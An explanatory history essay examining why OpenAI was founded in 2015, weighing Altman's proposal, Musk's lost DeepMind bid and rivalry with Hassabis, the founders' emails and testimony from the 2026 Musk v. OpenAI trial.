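OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory meant to keep Google from controlling advanced AI. Its founders thought such a laboratory was necessary in large part because Google had bought DeepMind nearly two years earlier. The sale was not the only cause, however. Elon Musk had tried and failed to stop it, but the first known proposal for OpenAI came from Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups. Without the sale, Altman might still have started a laboratory, though probably a smaller one.

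The evidence is better than for most of DeepMind's early history, because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and the case made many of the founders' emails public. The sworn testimony from the case needs more caution, because the witnesses were describing events about ten years old and Musk was asking for some $150 billion.

### Musk's investment and his bid

Musk met Demis Hassabis in about 2012, at a conference organised by Peter Thiel's investment fund. Hassabis then arranged a tour of SpaceX. Over lunch in the cafeteria, as Metz and colleagues tell it, Musk said he planned to colonise Mars so that people could escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow them there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology as it was created, although he normally put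 money only into companies he ran. His stake of about 3 per cent, with no board seat, fits that motive, since it let him follow the work but not direct it.

*Book review* suggests that Musk's boasting to Larry Page about his investment may have helped cause the sale, which Musk later opposed. Metz and colleagues mention no boast and write that Page wanted the company after seeing a demonstration of the Atari program.

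Musk probably tried to stop the deal too late. Metz and colleagues date Google's and Facebook's interest in buying DeepMind to the end of 2012, while Mallaby dates Musk's attempt to buy it to early 2014, only weeks before the sale closed. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) describes an hour-long Skype call in which Musk, at a party in Los Angeles, told Hassabis that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry". Hassabis preferred Google, mainly for its computers. None of these accounts gives the amount Musk offered.

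Musk made a profit on the sale but could no longer see DeepMind's work. Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter a year later, and that if he could not build AI himself, he wanted nobody to build it. Musk also began calling Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on.

### Altman's proposal

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a Manhattan Project for AI. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would be paid like start-up employees if the project succeeded. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. This is the earliest exchange in *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong compilation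 of emails from the court case and OpenAI's website.

Altman's reasoning was much the same as that of DeepMind's founders, but he applied it to the company that now owned them.

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would begin with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, California, and aim to create the first general AI. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the laboratory and decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

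The order of events that year matters for judging what caused what.

| Date in 2015 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | Altman proposes an AI laboratory to Musk | Email |
| 24 June | Musk agrees to Altman's fuller plan | Email |
| July | Page calls Musk a "speciesist" at Musk's birthday party | Later interviews; another account gives 2013 |
| 14 August | DeepMind's ethics board meets at SpaceX | Later interviews |
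| Some weeks after the party | Musk, Altman and several researchers have dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley | Later interviews |
| 20–22 November | The founders discuss OpenAI's legal form, and Musk promises money | Emails |
| 11 December | OpenAI launches | Emails and news reports |

### When did Page call Musk a "speciesist"?

Musk gave the jury a simpler explanation on 28 April 2026: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (quoted by Roytburg, 2026, in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The word is usually spelled "speciesist", and Page meant that Musk unfairly favoured humans over digital forms of life.

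Metz and colleagues place the argument beside a fire pit in the Napa Valley, on the first night of a party for Musk's 44th birthday. Page predicted that people would merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, with the best one winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a speciesist, which Musk later described as "the last straw".

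If the quarrel happened in July 2015, it cannot have been the origin of OpenAI, because Altman had sent his first email more than a month earlier and Musk had already agreed to the fuller plan. The quarrel could still have made Musk more determined, since he had agreed to the plan in June without spending anything and did not promise large sums until November.

Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013, according to a news article quoted in a reader's comment on the email compilation. If that is right, the quarrel could have been a reason for Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind, but he would then have waited about two years before backing a rival. July 2015 has better support, because Metz and colleagues interviewed two of the party's guests. Musk also said in a television interview that he used to stay at Page's house and talk late into the night about AI safety. They probably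 had this argument more than once, and the insult may be the part Musk remembers best.

Musk has also given another reason for the end of his friendship with Page. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes his pre-trial testimony of September 2025, in which he said that Page stopped speaking to him because Musk had recruited Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI. Sutskever, a Google researcher, had helped build the Toronto network that won the 2012 image recognition contest. By this account, OpenAI caused the break, so the break cannot have been a reason to found it.

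### The meeting at SpaceX

Musk became involved with DeepMind again through the ethics board that its founders had required Google to set up. The board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. According to R&D World, Page, Hassabis, Google's Eric Schmidt and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended. Musk concluded that the board was "basically bullshit".

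Four months later, Fortune (2015) named Musk and Hoffman among OpenAI's founders. Hassabis was furious. According to the passage of Mallaby's book that *Book review* quotes, he complained that DeepMind had invited the two men in good faith, and that they had listened to its plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross him".

The emails support part of this complaint. Musk had agreed to Altman's plan seven weeks before the meeting, so he was advising DeepMind on safety while preparing to back a competitor. There is no account of him telling Hassabis. If he kept the plan to himself, Hassabis had good reason to feel deceived.

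It is much less clear that Musk and Hoffman used what they had heard. The idea for OpenAI was older than the meeting, and none of the published emails shows its founders copying DeepMind's plans. But the compilation has no emails between 24 June and 20 November, when the founders would most likely have discussed any copying. The two men could also have learned something useful without copying, such as how quickly DeepMind was advancing or how little the board could do to restrain Google.

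R&D World's chronology would support Hassabis's case. In it, Musk gives up on the board and then arranges to see President Obama in May 2015, so the meeting at SpaceX would have come before Altman's first email or at about the same time. But Metz and colleagues give an exact date in August and spoke to three people familiar with the meeting, so their date is more likely.

### A billion-dollar promise

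By 20 November, Altman planned to put himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board of a nonprofit. Its rules would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wrote in an email that he wanted the nonprofit to be independent of Y Combinator, and that an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit would probably work better. OpenAI (2024) later published the email to show that he had questioned the nonprofit structure from the start.

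Altman and Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's first chief technology officer, meant to raise $100 million. Musk told them on 22 November that this would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. Facebook had no share in DeepMind, so by then Musk was thinking about rich competitors in general as well as Page.

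By Altman's account, DeepMind took OpenAI seriously. On the morning of the launch, he told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI, and that its staff were cornering recruits at a machine learning conference. He asked to raise every recruit's salary. The founding researchers had accepted $175,000 a year, and Brockman later wrote that they each received another $100,000 the day after the launch. Musk's welcome message on the afternoon of the launch described them as "outmanned and outgunned" by organisations they knew well.

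The founders put it more mildly in public. In his draft of the announcement, Altman wrote that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few", but he did not name Google or DeepMind.

### Measuring OpenAI against DeepMind

Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Hassabis wrote to Musk to object to its promise to share its work. The sender's name is blacked out in the compilation, but Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a report on the trial, identifies him. He warned that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. According to a blog post he cited, if unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, publishing the methods helps whoever is least careful.

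Sutskever conceded much of this in an email to Musk and the others. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup". OpenAI's founders had privately limited their commitment to openness within a month of announcing it.

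Musk's emails over the next three years keep returning to DeepMind.

| Date | What Musk wrote |
|---|---|
| 19 February 2016 | DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" within two or three years probably exceeds 10 per cent |
| 22 February 2016 | DeepMind is causing him "extreme mental stress", and its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" |
| Later in 2016 | OpenAI is not on a path to catch up, and making it a nonprofit may have been a mistake |
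| 31 January 2018 | OpenAI is on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" |
| 26 December 2018 | OpenAI has no chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google unless it changes dramatically; humanity's future is in Hassabis's hands |

These emails show why Musk was still worried after OpenAI was founded, but they are weaker evidence of why he helped to found it. DeepMind announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, so some of his alarm in February may have been new.

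Others came to share Musk's suspicion of Hassabis, or at least found it useful. In September 2017, when Musk was demanding control of a planned commercial version of OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that they too feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so letting Musk become a dictator would also be a bad idea. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down. Musk doubted he could do so "in a meaningful way".

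In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, questioned whether OpenAI could be a counterweight to Google. He argued that it could not raise money on Google's scale, and that Google could easily copy whatever it published, so OpenAI might be helping Google for free. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and Musk agreed that nothing else had even a small chance. Altman and the others refused, and Musk left the board that month or the next.

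### What the trial added

Brockman testified that Musk had talked about Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and was "very consistent and fixated" on him. At a dinner with Musk and Altman to discuss AI, the first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking was, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Brockman had reason to make Musk look obsessive, because Musk was suing him. But Musk's own emails support Brockman's testimony, as does Mallaby's account of the evil genius remarks.

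Musk's testimony that OpenAI was founded as a selfless response to a careless Google also helped his case, which accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested during cross-examination that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. Musk acknowledged that xAI, the AI company he had started in 2023, was run for profit. His November 2015 email also shows that he did not object to a commercial company at the beginning.

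None of this means that Musk's fear of Google was insincere. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reported that in 2015 he also gave $10 million to an institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked on the risks of AI. That gift didn't give him control of a laboratory. In an email of April 2016, long before any lawsuit, he wrote that they had created OpenAI because no one company or person should control AI. He was replying to a journalist's question, so he may have chosen the most flattering reason, but it agrees with Altman's first message.

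The court did not decide between these accounts. A nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 because he had brought them too late, Deseret News (2026) reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld the verdict, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on the appeal is known as of early December 2026.

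### Would any one motive have been enough?

Musk's resentment over the lost bid would probably not have produced OpenAI by itself. He had the money to start a laboratory at any time after January 2014, yet no known document shows him planning one in the sixteen months before Altman wrote to him. None of the published emails from 2015 mentions the bid. His resentment does help explain why he attacked Hassabis personally and wanted to spend so much. Mallaby dates Musk's dislike of Hassabis to 2014, after DeepMind turned him down.

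There is much better evidence that fear of Google's control was a motive. Altman expressed it in his first email, and Musk had expressed it to Hassabis before the sale. This fear alone had not been enough to start a laboratory in 2014, but it gave Altman and Musk a shared purpose once one of them had a plan.

Part of that fear did not depend on DeepMind. Google already had Google Brain, Sutskever and the rest of the Toronto group. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning in about 2015, and mentioned both DeepMind and Google Brain. Altman did not mention DeepMind in his May 2015 email. But DeepMind was the part of Google whose founders had set out to build AGI, and when Musk wrote about losing the race, he usually named it or Hassabis.

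The researchers' wish for an open laboratory mattered most for hiring. Brockman wanted OpenAI to be a neutral group that collaborated widely, and some people gave up a lot to join. One founding researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Another had an offer of $250,000 from DeepMind, less than OpenAI was paying after its first pay rise, so not everyone made a financial sacrifice. These researchers could not have paid for a laboratory themselves, and those who only wanted to publish could have stayed at a university. Sutskever's email about openness suggests that he valued it partly as a way to recruit people.

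Altman's plan comes closest to explaining OpenAI's founding by itself. He had an organisation, a building and wealthy contacts, and he had thought of a nonprofit before Musk agreed to anything. The donations also suggest that he could have managed without Musk. According to OpenAI's own blog post, as reported by Fortune (2024), other donors gave the nonprofit over $90 million, while Musk gave it under $45 million, which was less than a third of the money.

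The donation totals understate Musk's contribution. They cover several years, so his share of the earliest money may have been larger, and some of the other donors may have given because he did. His pledge allowed a laboratory with a handful of staff to announce $1 billion in funding. He also helped persuade Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, to leave Google (Fortune, 2023). Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes Altman calling Musk a "critical contributor". Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit at the time and had good reason to play down Musk's role.

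The sale probably mattered more to Musk's decision than to Altman's. If DeepMind had stayed independent, Musk would have kept his stake and some view of its work, and Hassabis would not have turned him down in favour of Page. If Musk had bought DeepMind, he would have owned one of the leading AGI laboratories and had little reason to pay for another. Altman could have written much the same email in either case, since Google would still have had Google Brain. But he would have had more trouble getting a billion-dollar promise in reply, and he might not have recruited Sutskever.

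Mallaby writes that for people who shared Hassabis's hope of a single leading project, OpenAI's founding was like the serpent's arrival in the Garden of Eden. But Hassabis had helped cause that founding by selling DeepMind to Google, which others in the field already feared.
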